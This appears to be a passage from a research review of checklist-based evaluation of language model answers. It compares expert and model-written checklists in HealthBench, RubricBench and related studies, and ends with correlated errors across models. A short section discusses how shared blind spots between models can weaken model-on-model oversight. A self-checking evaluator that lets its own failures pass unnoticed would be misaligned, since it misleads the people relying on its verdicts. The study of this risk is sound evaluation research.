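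### Requirements that seem too obvious to write down

People who know a subject well may leave out a requirement because they can't imagine an answer getting it wrong, or because they think the wording already implies it. In an example of the second kind, two participants in the EvalGen sessions had the same criterion, that the output should contain no entities with hashtags. One meant that a name appearing only as a hashtag should not be extracted, while the other wanted the name without the # symbol. EvalGen produced the same check for both, which looked for a # in the output. For the first participant, an answer that listed "Nike" when the source text had only "#Nike" would wrongly pass. Shankar and colleagues attribute some mismatches of this sort to tacit criteria, meaning things participants wanted but never put into words.

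HealthBench probably contains a medical example. A 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have, and the checklist implies that the question is about bowel cancer. Clinicians reviewed this checklist for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, and one rewrote two of its items. One new item states in part that "a negative fecal occult blood test should be repeated yearly", with a colonoscopy after a positive one. The other lists symptoms, such as blood in the stool, that call for seeing a doctor instead of screening.

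Unless another item in the original list covered these points, an answer could have satisfied the list while recommending a stool test without explaining what to do about the result. Any doctor knows that a positive test leads to a colonoscopy, so the original writer may have taken this for granted. The writer may also have considered it and judged it unnecessary, or may have been thinking of a country where colonoscopy is the usual first test.

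Psychologists call the difficulty of imagining what others don't know the curse of knowledge. It is a plausible cause of omissions in expert-written checklists, but none of the studies discussed here tested it. Researchers could test it by having specialists and competent non-specialists write checklists for the same questions, then counting the requirements that only the specialists omit. If the curse of knowledge causes these omissions, the missing requirements should mostly be elementary.

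The comparison by Furuhashi and colleagues fits this explanation, since the items that only GPT-4o wrote often concerned things the task didn't state. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that people get tired of writing items and models don't. What people leave out also depends on who they are. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* describes lay users as paying more attention to clarity, readability, format and tone, and less to technical correctness, so they probably leave out quite different things than a doctor would.

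### How one good solution becomes a demand

Before the rewrite, the two screening items gave 7 points each for things the user apparently hadn't asked about. One rewarded a list of other screenings and checks, including mammography, hearing, vision and vaccinations, and the other rewarded general lifestyle advice. Four other items in the same checklist penalised straying from the question, so an answer had to risk those penalties to earn the 14 points.

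These items may come from a physician's idea of a good consultation. A doctor seeing a 50-year-old patient might well also bring up blood pressure and vaccinations, and a checklist writer who imagines that conversation may list everything in it. The writer has then made one good way to answer the only way to get full marks, as with the museum in the walking tour example.

Disputed items of this kind are not rare in HealthBench, but their frequency is hard to estimate. The clinicians flagged 67 items while preparing the Japanese version. About a third of the problems came from the original checklists and included contradictions, duplicates, unfinished text and questionable content. About eighteen more arose in the drafts for the Japanese version, some of which were too long and added new requirements. Reviewers also sometimes keep a requirement they doubt. For example, they questioned the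 evidence for an item that penalised recommending cold for leg cramps, but kept it with a note.

Other items turn a sound requirement into an exact one. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a medical assistant, reproduce four items for a HealthBench question about a patient with haemophilia. The patient has a large joint bleed, and his or her blood pressure is still falling after treatment with clotting factor. The items are as follows:

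| What the item checks | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first 1–2 sentences | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives specific dosing | +8 |

In an emergency, the call for help should come early, but an answer that puts it in the third sentence and does everything else right gets 15 of 25 points on these four items, or 0.60. The item on dosing is more debatable. The user doesn't mention the type of haemophilia or the patient's weight, so a cautious answer might ask for these or refer the user to a haematologist. A physician could reply that a colleague in this situation needs a number, and that a dose per kilogram would be enough. The company's assistant discussed dosing without giving a value and got no points for the item.

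*ResearchRubrics* documents how an item can become stricter during review. One expert drafts the prompt and the items, another discusses them with the first until both are satisfied, and a third makes final changes. (These experts have a strong background in science or technology and know the field of their prompts, but they aren't necessarily specialists in it.) In the paper's example, the task is to decide whether social media has done society more good than harm. An item on the breadth of the answer went through three versions:

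1. The first draft asks whether the answer discusses different subjects, such as politics.
2. After the second expert's review, the answer has to identify "a few key areas" in which social media has an impact.
3. The final version requires at least five societal domains.

The final prompt calls for an analysis across "key domains of society". The part of the prompt printed in the paper doesn't specify how many domains. Unless the rest does, an excellent report on four domains would fail a 5-point item on the number of domains.

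The same checklist gives 3 points for discussing laws or regulation. The part of the prompt printed in the paper doesn't require this, and a writer could weigh the benefits of social media against its harms without it. The first expert's draft already had an item on government rules, and the reviewers improved its wording but kept the requirement. Even three people may therefore keep an unrequested item if it seems reasonable to all of them. The example may be simplified for illustration, and a single item can't show how often this happens.

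Sharma and colleagues, however, distinguish items an answer must meet to be sufficient from optional ones. If the item on regulation is optional, an answer without it can still be sufficient, although it can't get full marks. An annotator looking for rigid items might still flag such a checklist.

Changing "a few" to "at least five" helps judges agree, because they may differ on what counts as a few. The desire for agreement could also explain the first two sentences in the haemophilia item and part of the Snorkel AI comparison, in which human-written checklists had more rigid items and fewer subjective ones than synthetic checklists. Writers who are told to make every item objective may replace a vague but fair requirement with a precise one that is too strict.

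This too is conjecture, and the differences between the sources could produce the same pattern. A fairly easy test would be to have two groups of experts write checklists for the same tasks, with only one group told to avoid subjective terms, and then have other experts count the good answers each checklist fails. A writer can sometimes avoid the choice by stating an item's purpose along with its threshold. In the haemophilia case, the item could require the call for help to come before any treatment advice, which a judge can verify without counting sentences.

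## What models omit and over-specify

RubricBench has both human-written and model-written checklists for the same tasks, which makes the differences between them easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They conclude that models can judge well with a good checklist but can't yet write one.

### Answers that look better than they are

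Each task in RubricBench has two answers and a label for the one people preferred. The 1,147 pairs come from existing collections of human preferences, most of which consist of easy pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if it met at least one of these conditions:

1. The task combines several requirements, some of them implicit.
2. The worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting, or sounds more confident or professional.
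3. Models that judged the pair made at least two different errors of reasoning, such as inventing a step or losing track of an instruction.

About 37 per cent of the pairs are general chat, 24 per cent programming, 24 per cent science and mathematics, 9 per cent instruction following and 7 per cent safety. The human checklists usually have four to six items. The annotators wrote them from the task alone. The team later tried them out on other models' answers, but ran no comparable trial of the model-written checklists.

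Each judge model then picked the better of two answers under three conditions: with no checklist, with its own checklist, and with the human-written one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### How much of the human checklists the models recovered

Five published methods for generating checklists produced these results under the strict matching rule. The second column is recall, and the third is the unmatched rate.

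| Method | Items per task | Human items recovered | Own items without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics (as a prompt) | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Even CheckEval, the best method, missed nearly half of the human items. Writing more items helped only a little. Auto-Rubric's checklists are three times as long as RocketEval's but recovered 5 percentage points more of the human items. Zhang and colleagues think CheckEval leads because it starts from broad criteria that people wrote. Length alone doesn't explain its lead, since the OpenRubrics checklists are longer.

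### What the gap does to the verdicts

The next table shows how often seven judges picked the answer that people preferred. Within each row, only the checklist changes.

| Judge | No checklist | Its own | Human | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
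| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

The stronger models gained nearly as much from the human checklists as the weaker ones did. With only two randomly chosen human items per task, Gemini-3-Flash was right in 75.4 per cent of cases, far more often than with any complete model-written checklist.

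People also judge less accurately with a model's checklist than with a human one. Two annotators who judged 100 of the pairs were right in 92 per cent of cases with the human checklists, but in only 61 per cent with Gemini's. Gemini's own accuracy dropped from 83 to 54 per cent. So the problem isn't only in how models apply a checklist. However, the study doesn't report how well the annotators judged without a checklist, so the 31-point difference may come from misleading items in Gemini's checklists, useful hints in the human ones, or both.

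More computation didn't close the gap. Going from 4 to 32 generated samples lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent and left Gemini-3-Flash at about 57. Repeated self-revision changed either model's accuracy by at most one point. *Rubricon* found a small benefit from sampling. Merging five GPT-5.1 drafts for each task raised the average correlation with expert-checklist scores from 0.364 to 0.402, but the correlation was still modest and the merged checklists averaged 103 items.

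### Requests that a model should not simply carry out

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests that nobody can fulfil as written. In the first, a user wants Java code that converts queries from SQL, a standard database language, into queries for the MongoDB database, and the code should "handle all the cases". SQL has too many features for that to be realistic. The human checklist has three requirements:

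- The answer says that covering all cases is impossible or unrealistic.
- It states which subset of SQL it supports and what it leaves out.
- Its code implements that subset.

The model's checklist takes "all the cases" literally. It requires the JSqlParser software library and a particular programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. It has no item on feasibility.

Answer A is a partial converter that claims to handle everything. Answer B explains why no converter can handle everything and offers one for a limited subset. B wins under the human checklist because A meets hardly any of the three requirements, but A wins under the model's checklist because B doesn't meet the completeness requirement. The model's checklist omits the most important requirement and calls for a library that a good answer doesn't need.

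The example may be less clear-cut than this summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues use the same request in a table of judging errors, where a judge wrongly prefers an answer that compiles but has only comments in place of the conversion code. That table may use a different pair of answers, but if the pair is the same, the honest answer didn't work either.

The second request is "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The user gives no interest rate. If the sum is a single deposit, it grows to about 291,000 at 3 per cent a year and to about 519,000 at 5 per cent. The human checklist requires an answer to point out the missing information, ask for it, and avoid a specific calculation based on guesses. The model's checklist tests whether the arithmetic is right, so an answer that calculates a result at an assumed 3 per cent does well on it. An answer that asks for the rate fails because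 it gives no number.

The model's checklist is clearly worse here, since it has no item for the missing rate. But the human-written one may be too strict. A third answer could give the results for 2, 4 and 6 per cent, say that these rates are only examples, and ask which one applies. Many users would prefer that to an answer that only asks for the rate, but it arguably fails the human-written checklist's item against calculating with guessed values.

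In both cases the model treated the request as sound and wrote items for carrying it out. This may be partly due to how Zhang and colleagues prompted it. Their prompt for the OpenRubrics checklists gives the goal as judging whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives in the original instruction". It does ask for implicit constraints, but its examples are answering every sub-question and keeping to the context. Nothing in the prompt suggests checking whether the request is possible, clear or acceptable. The human annotators, by contrast, worked with categories that included safety.

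### The gap by type of task

The same prompt produced these results with DeepSeek-v3.2:

| Type of task | No checklist | Its own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 32.3% | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| General chat | 26.5% | 61.3% | 79.7% |
| Programming | 46.9% | 58.7% | 92.6% |
| Science and mathematics | 56.0% | 55.6% | 89.2% |
| Safety | 33.8% | 31.3% | 95.0% |

The model's own checklists helped most with instruction following and chat. For instruction following, the human checklists added only 8 more points, presumably because such tasks state most of their requirements. The model's own checklists made no difference in science and mathematics, possibly because a useful item often has to state the correct result or a likely mistake, so the writer has to solve the problem first.

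The gap is largest for safety. When DeepSeek-v3.2 used its own checklists, it picked the better answer in only about 25 of 80 pairs, so the checklists usually led it to the wrong answer. In one of these tasks, a user asks for a detailed, fetishistic description of a real singer's headless body. The human checklist requires a short, respectful refusal. The model's checklist has items on dialogue, sensory detail and completing the story, all of which a refusal fails.

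Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack the "safety awareness" to propose refusal as a requirement. Results from *Support Vector Rubrics* suggest that the procedure for writing checklists matters too. Using its own checklists, Gemini-3-Flash was right on 25.3 per cent of the safety pairs with the OpenRubrics prompt and 50.0 per cent in *Support Vector Rubrics*. The two studies had the model write its checklists differently, but they may differ in other ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The higher score is still no better than guessing, whereas another judge in the same study reached 92.5 per cent with human checklists.

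### Would the gap be as large on ordinary tasks?

The selection of pairs exaggerates the problem in at least one way, because two of the three conditions favour pairs that mislead models. This is also why some judges do worse than chance without a checklist. A 27-point gap on these pairs doesn't imply the same gap on everyday requests.

*Support Vector Rubrics* also tested GPT-OSS-120B on three broader collections of answer pairs. Using its own checklists, the model averaged 78.5 per cent accuracy on these collections, compared with 59.0 per cent on RubricBench. The collections have no human-written checklists, so the gap between human and model checklists is unknown, but it can't exceed 21.5 points. A gap that large would require perfect accuracy with human checklists, and on RubricBench the judge is still wrong about one time in six when using them.

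But the same test gives another reason to distrust model-written checklists. The model averaged 87.0 per cent on the broader collections without a checklist, and judged worse after writing one. It had apparently noticed differences between the answers that its checklist left out. RubricBench, with its misleading pairs, doesn't show this harm from omissions.

Whether a model's own checklist beats no checklist seems to depend on procedural details. Zhang and colleagues found a gain for each of their seven judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* found gains for two judges and losses for three, and the averages with and without checklists differed by only 0.1 points (57.3 and 57.4 per cent). On the same 1,147 pairs, GPT-4o-mini gained 6.5 points in the first study and lost 4.3 in the second. The advantage of human checklists is more robust. GPT-OSS-120B, the only judge tested with them in both studies,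 showed an advantage of 28.3 points in one and 24.1 in the other.

### Do the human labels and human checklists share tastes?

RubricBench counts a verdict as right if it matches a human preference, and people also wrote the better-performing checklists. If the people who labeled the preferences and those who wrote the checklists both like brief answers and dislike speculation, human checklists will predict human labels partly because of that shared taste. A model's checklist could then cover a task equally well and still score lower.

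In the main experiment in *Support Vector Rubrics*, general criteria learned from human preferences worked almost as well as human checklists. A model compared the better and worse answers in a large set of human preferences and built a bank of criteria. Training then set how much each criterion should count and which tasks it suits. For a new task, the system selects six criteria without seeing the answers. Using this bank, with no checklists written for individual tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8 per cent on RubricBench, compared with 83.1 per cent using the human checklists.

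Most of that success came from the learned weights. When the researchers gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3 per cent, only about 5 points above the model's own checklists. The training preferences come from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. The researchers removed examples whose text overlapped with the benchmarks, but this doesn't remove tastes that HelpSteer3's raters share.

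The bank and the human checklists reach nearly the same accuracy by getting different pairs right:

| | Human checklist right | Human checklist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned bank right | 798 | 152 |
| Learned bank wrong | 155 | 42 |

They differ on 307 pairs, or 26.8 per cent, which is close to the 28 per cent or so expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Accuracy on RubricBench is therefore a poor guide to what a checklist covers.

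Both kinds of checklist also have gaps. In one task, the user wants a polite email saying that they have no partners yet and will follow up later. People preferred a short reply, but the human checklist favoured a longer one that mentioned language practice sessions the user hadn't asked about. In another task, the user wants a self-introduction polished for a graduate school application. The bank's criteria favoured a clearly structured list of suggestions over a revised text, because none of them checked whether the answer had polished the introduction, while the human checklist had an item for this.

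Shared taste probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of human checklists. In programming, where correctness should count for more than style, DeepSeek-v3.2 was 34 points better with the human checklists. The safety, SQL and savings examples also show omissions that matter regardless of taste. The share of the 22-to-28-point advantage due to such omissions is unknown, because RubricBench has no measure of quality independent of human preferences.

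### How far would a second human writer agree?

A model's checklist item that matches none of the experts' items may be a sensible requirement they left out, and some of the experts' items may be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues report that the expert checklists in FrontierFinance, one of their three financial benchmarks, list many facts that the query doesn't request. A model that keeps to the query would have low recall on these checklists without omitting anything the user needs, while a model that adds plausible facts indiscriminately could have higher recall. EvalAgent agreed with the experts' scores about as well as Lee and colleagues' own generator did on this benchmark, but not on the other two.

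A fairer standard for models is how well one expert's checklist recovers another's. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the two RubricBench annotators' separate lists overlapped. Without that figure, a recall of 54 per cent is hard to interpret, because it would be poor if a second expert typically recovered 90 per cent but unremarkable if the typical figure were 60.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives some idea of how much human writers differ. Its graders wrote checklists independently. On average, a checklist had 10.7 items and two checklists differed by 3.6 items. If this is a difference in length, a typical pair might have 9 and 12.5 items. Even if every item in the shorter checklist had a match in the longer one, 28 per cent of the longer one's items would be unmatched. The unmatched share is probably higher, since two people rarely choose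 the same nine items.

In that study, scores from model-generated checklists correlated with the graders' scores at 0.54, which the researchers describe as close to the agreement among the graders themselves. For one case, the graders' checklists gave scores ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. The study's result seems much more favourable to models than RubricBench's. However, the questions had reference solutions from instructors, so checklist writers had less to work out than with an open-ended request. Similar scores also don't show that the checklists contain similar items.

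### Specialist documents and newer models

Models may omit more when a task depends on professional conventions. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 kinds of specialist writing, each with a checklist that experts in the field designed or validated. The checklist for a legal case summary has 26 items, the one for a clinical note has 29 and the one for a molecule description has 6. Experts took more than ten hours to create the legal checklist, which includes the cause of action, the law it rests on and the remedy sought.

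Ruan and colleagues state that language models couldn't yet write criteria of this quality. Their benchmark dates from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this may not be true of current models. A missing item would matter more here than in RubricBench, because each checklist applies to every document of its kind. If the legal checklist omitted the remedy, nobody would check for it in any of the 100 case summaries.

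Newer models had not closed the gap on RubricBench by mid-2026. With their own checklists, GPT-5.4 judged 60.3 per cent of the pairs correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 64.4 per cent. *Rubricon*, which appeared in October 2026, tested six methods and found accuracies from 52.4 to 59.8 per cent. Four of the six had sample answers to work from. *Rubricon* also excluded comparisons in which the two answers' scores were nearly tied, about half of the total for the best method. Excluding close calls should raise accuracy, so the low figures are a bad sign for these methods. However, the prompt-based methods, including the paper's own, used the older GPT-5.1, so the results don't show what a model from late 2026 could do.

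The medical comparison by Skalnes and colleagues includes newer models as checklist writers, including Claude Opus 5. Revising answers to meet every generated item raised their scores on the physicians' checklists little or not at all. In a reverse test, GPT-5.6-Terra made minimal changes to each answer until it failed every generated item. The changed answers also failed a substantial share of the physicians' items that they had met before.

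The models' checklists thus cover many things that make a medical answer acceptable but few that would make an acceptable answer better. They could help detect when an update has made a medical assistant worse, but they are poor targets for improving one. Opus 5 had only a small advantage over the two open-weight models. On measures from earlier research, none of its leads over DeepSeek-V4-Flash was statistically significant, so choosing a stronger model may not fix the omissions.

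### Do models or people write more rigid items?

RubricBench and the Snorkel AI comparison seem to contradict each other on rigidity. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate individual checklist items from 1 to 5 for how rigid they are and, separately, for how necessary they are to the user's intent:

| | Human items (574) | Model items (732) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rigidity | 3.26 | 3.39 |
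| Extremely rigid (5) | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Average necessity | 3.83 | 3.68 |
| Rigid but unnecessary | 8.4% | 13.7% |

The averages are close, but extreme rigidity is about two thirds more common in the models' items. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the items were independent, but items from the same checklist probably resemble one another, which makes the result somewhat less certain. By contrast, the Snorkel AI researchers found misaligned or rigid items in 63.2 per cent of human-written checklists and 20.0 per cent of synthetic ones.

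The two studies define rigidity differently. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave a rigidity score of 5 to any item that enforces exact wording, formatting or word counts, and was instructed to ignore whether the task calls for this. An item requiring "exactly five bullet points" is therefore rated extremely rigid even if the user asked for five. The Snorkel AI annotators did not count strictness that the task imposes as rigidity, but they did count items that grade the wrong objective. The closest equivalent in RubricBench is the share of items that are rigid but unnecessary, and that share is again higher for models.

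The bigger difference is the unit. Zhang and colleagues counted items, while the Snorkel AI researchers counted checklists with at least one such item. Their human-written checklists were probably much longer, so more of them could count as rigid. Suppose that RubricBench's rates applied to human-written checklists of 26 items, the average in ResearchRubrics, and to model-written ones of 8 items, about the average for OpenRubrics on HealthBench in the tests for *Rubricon*. If rigid items occurred independently of one another, the chance of finding at least one would be:

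human-written: 1 − (1 − 0.084)²⁶ ≈ 90 per cent

model-written: 1 − (1 − 0.137)⁸ ≈ 69 per cent

So people could write rigid items less often than models and still produce more checklists that contain at least one. The calculation doesn't reproduce the 63 and 20 per cent figures, but it shows that the two findings can both be true.

The human writers in the two studies also had different instructions. RubricBench's annotators wrote only essential conditions, and a reviewer removed anything subjective or non-essential. ResearchRubrics' reviewers made items more specific, for example by changing "a few key areas" to "at least five". Neither study can separate the effect of who wrote the checklist from the effect of the instructions they followed.

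RubricBench is the better evidence on whether people or models write more rigid items, because it compares individual items written for the same benchmark. But it relies on a single small model's ratings, and its human writers had unusually restrictive guidelines. It is unclear whether people would still write fewer rigid items than a model if both had the same instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the correlation between an item's rigidity and its necessity, which was 0.306 for human items and 0.133 for model items. Neither correlation is strong, but people were more likely than models to be strict about something the task needs. In a model's checklist, an item's strictness is a very poor guide to its importance. Reviewers should therefore check whether the task requires a named tool, an exact number or a fixed format before deducting points from an answer that lacks it.

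## Whether a model's checklist misses the model's own failures

Omitting a requirement from a checklist does harm only when an answer violates that requirement. If every plan for the walking tour includes rest breaks, a checklist without that item gives the same scores as a complete one. The harm therefore depends on whether the evaluated model tends to violate the requirements that the checklist writer tends to omit. This is a particular worry when the same model writes both the checklist and the answers.

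### The claim as a formula

For a requirement r, let a(r) be the chance that the checklist writer omits it and b(r) the chance that the evaluated model violates it. If the writer doesn't see the answer and the model doesn't see the checklist, the chance of an undetected failure is a(r) × b(r). Its average over all requirements is:

E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E stands for the average. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the requirements the writer omits more often than average tend to be the ones the model violates more often than average. A shared blind spot means that this covariance is positive.

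Suppose a writer omits 30 per cent of requirements on average and a model violates 30 per cent. If the two are unrelated, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of requirements end in an undetected failure. But the same averages can produce quite different results:

| Relation between omissions and violations | Easier half of the requirements | Harder half | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.13 |
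| None | a = 0.3, b = 0.1 | a = 0.3, b = 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Opposite | a = 0.5, b = 0.1 | a = 0.1, b = 0.5 | 0.05 |

"Easier" here means easier for the evaluated model. In the top row, the covariance is 0.04, and the checklist misses 43 per cent of the model's failures instead of 30 per cent.

A writer with a positive covariance can still be a good choice. A writer who omits each requirement with probability 0.5 shares no blind spots with anyone, but leaves 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent of requirements as undetected failures, which is worse than the top row. Some requirements, such as a public toilet on the route, are easy for everyone to forget, so a positive covariance doesn't show that the writer and the evaluated model are unusually alike. Replacing the writer helps only if the new writer has a smaller covariance with the evaluated model or omits fewer requirements overall.

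### Programs that fail together

This reasoning comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers proposed having several teams write the same safety-critical program separately and deciding each result by a vote among the programs' outputs. They hoped the programs would rarely fail on the same input.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why separate work isn't enough. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two such programs both fail on x with a chance of θ(x)², and the average over all inputs is:

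E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independent programs would, even if the teams never communicate. In *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) modeled two teams using different methods, so that different inputs could be hard for each. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. The checklist formula is their formula, with writing a checklist and answering the task as the two methods.

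In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, which called for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, with 23 failing on fewer than one input in a thousand and six of those never failing. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

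Defenders of the method disputed how far an experiment with students on one problem applies to professional teams. The experiment is relevant to checklists because the programmers were different people who didn't consult each other. A human checklist writer can therefore share blind spots with a model, and two models from different companies can share them too.

### Reasons to expect sharing, and reasons not to

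A model's checklist may miss the same things as its answer because both start from the same reading of the task. A model that doesn't consider how "elderly visitors" should affect the route of a walking tour will plan a brisk tour and also leave rest breaks off the checklist. Training reinforces this: if the texts a model learned from seldom mention seating when they describe city walks, neither its plan nor its checklist is likely to mention it.

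A model's checklist might catch the model's own failures because listing a requirement is easier than meeting it. The three-hour limit is in the request, so any model will write an item for it, but the model may still add up the walking times wrongly and plan a four-hour tour. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) mention a similar gap between producing a solution and checking one, and note that using models to supervise other models has shown promise on tasks where checking is easier. They add that similarity between the models may still matter there.

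A simple model combines the two arguments. Suppose that a requirement fails to occur to the model with a chance of a(r), whether it is writing a checklist or answering. If the requirement doesn't occur to it, the answer violates it. If it does, the answer still violates it with a chance of s, through a slip such as the wrong addition. Then b = a + (1 − a)s, and if s is the same for every requirement:

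Cov(a, b) = (1 − s) × Var(a)

With no slips, this gives a covariance of 0.04, as in the top row. If the model slips half the time, the covariance drops to 0.02. Slips that are equally likely for every requirement therefore shrink the covariance but can't make it negative. It could be negative only if slips were concentrated in requirements that the model nearly always lists, such as word limits and totals.

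This account is crude. A prompt for a checklist asks directly for requirements, so the model should overlook fewer of them than when it is writing an answer, and a plan may include benches by luck. But the account suggests that a self-written checklist should catch the model's slips much more reliably than its oversights. The share of its own failures that a model's checklist misses would then depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

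### Whether each model has criteria of its own

The covariance can be positive only if a writer omits some requirements more consistently than others. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) used a procedure called GER-Eval to study how consistent models' criteria are. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote general criteria with rating scales, usually five to eight for each of four kinds of text: dialogue replies, news summaries, biomedical summaries and answers to instructions. The models then scored texts using their own criteria, human criteria or another model's criteria.

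Siro and colleagues conclude that models interpret their own criteria best, human criteria moderately well and other models' criteria least consistently, so that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". Their figures don't support ranking a model's own criteria above human ones. The researchers measured consistency by the correlation between a model's scores with and without graded examples in the prompt. Over the 20 combinations of model and dataset, that correlation averages 0.71 with the model's own criteria and 0.76 with the human ones.

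The evidence on transfer between models is mixed. When all five models applied criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama to dialogue replies, their scores mostly correlated at 0.7 to 0.9. On biomedical summaries, the correlations were below 0.3. The models may understand the criteria differently, but the low correlations could also be noise. When the models scored the same summaries using human criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30, so the models may have been poor judges of biomedical text.

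The criteria that the lists omit matter more here than how models apply the lists. In the comparison, GPT-4o and Llama each have seven criteria for biomedical summaries. Both lists include relevance, clarity and accuracy, and Llama's "completeness" is close to GPT-4o's "coverage". Only GPT-4o's list includes use of terminology, and only Llama's includes coherence. A summary that presents its findings in a muddled order would therefore fail one of Llama's criteria but perhaps none of GPT-4o's.

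An experiment by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gives clearer evidence of stable choices, although it concerns fiction. Ten models each chose the 20 most useful of 200 ready-made constraints for a story, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Stable choices also mean that a model repeatedly leaves out the same constraints. If checklist writing works similarly, a(r) differs between requirements in a way characteristic of each model. The experiment doesn't show whether a model's stories would also neglect the constraints it leaves out.

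### How far the errors of different models coincide

Many more studies compare the mistakes different models make on the same task. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice.

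After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more on HELM and 6.6 points more on the second leaderboard, where a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues' measure shows whether two models make the same mistake once both are wrong, but not whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Goel and colleagues use a measure that takes both into account:

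κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance level accounts for each model's accuracy, because two very accurate models agree on most questions by being right. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The study applied the measure to 130 models and compared only models of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues warn that this could leave shared blind spots when models supervise other models.

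Those models date from early 2025 or before, but more recent work supports the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. On the benchmark RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The open-weight judges were also less accurate, so although an open-weight model may be less likely to share a leading model's errors when writing a checklist for its answers, it may omit more requirements overall.

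*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides the closest comparison of a model with itself. It tested fifteen small models on estimating quantities that nobody could look up quickly. Errors correlated at 0.91 when the same model estimated the same quantities twice, and at 0.59 between two different models. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. If a model's checklist omissions and its violations followed the same pattern, having a different model write the checklist would remove some of the dependence between them but leave much of it.

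Using several models may not fill the gap either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions. That share, 3.3 per cent, is small but far higher than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest, and it was still higher than expected when only one model per company was included. Some requirements may likewise be missing from every model's checklist.

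A high correlation between models' errors is not always evidence of a shared weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always say 50 per cent have perfectly correlated errors even if they share no knowledge. The human range also comes from a different study, so the contrast may be partly an artefact.

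Each of these studies compares models on a single task. Together they make it plausible that two models overlook the same requirements when both write checklists, or violate the same ones when both answer. None measures the covariance between overlooking a requirement when writing a checklist and violating it when answering, which could be considerably smaller than the covariance within either task, given the argument about slips.

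### Models that take their own tests

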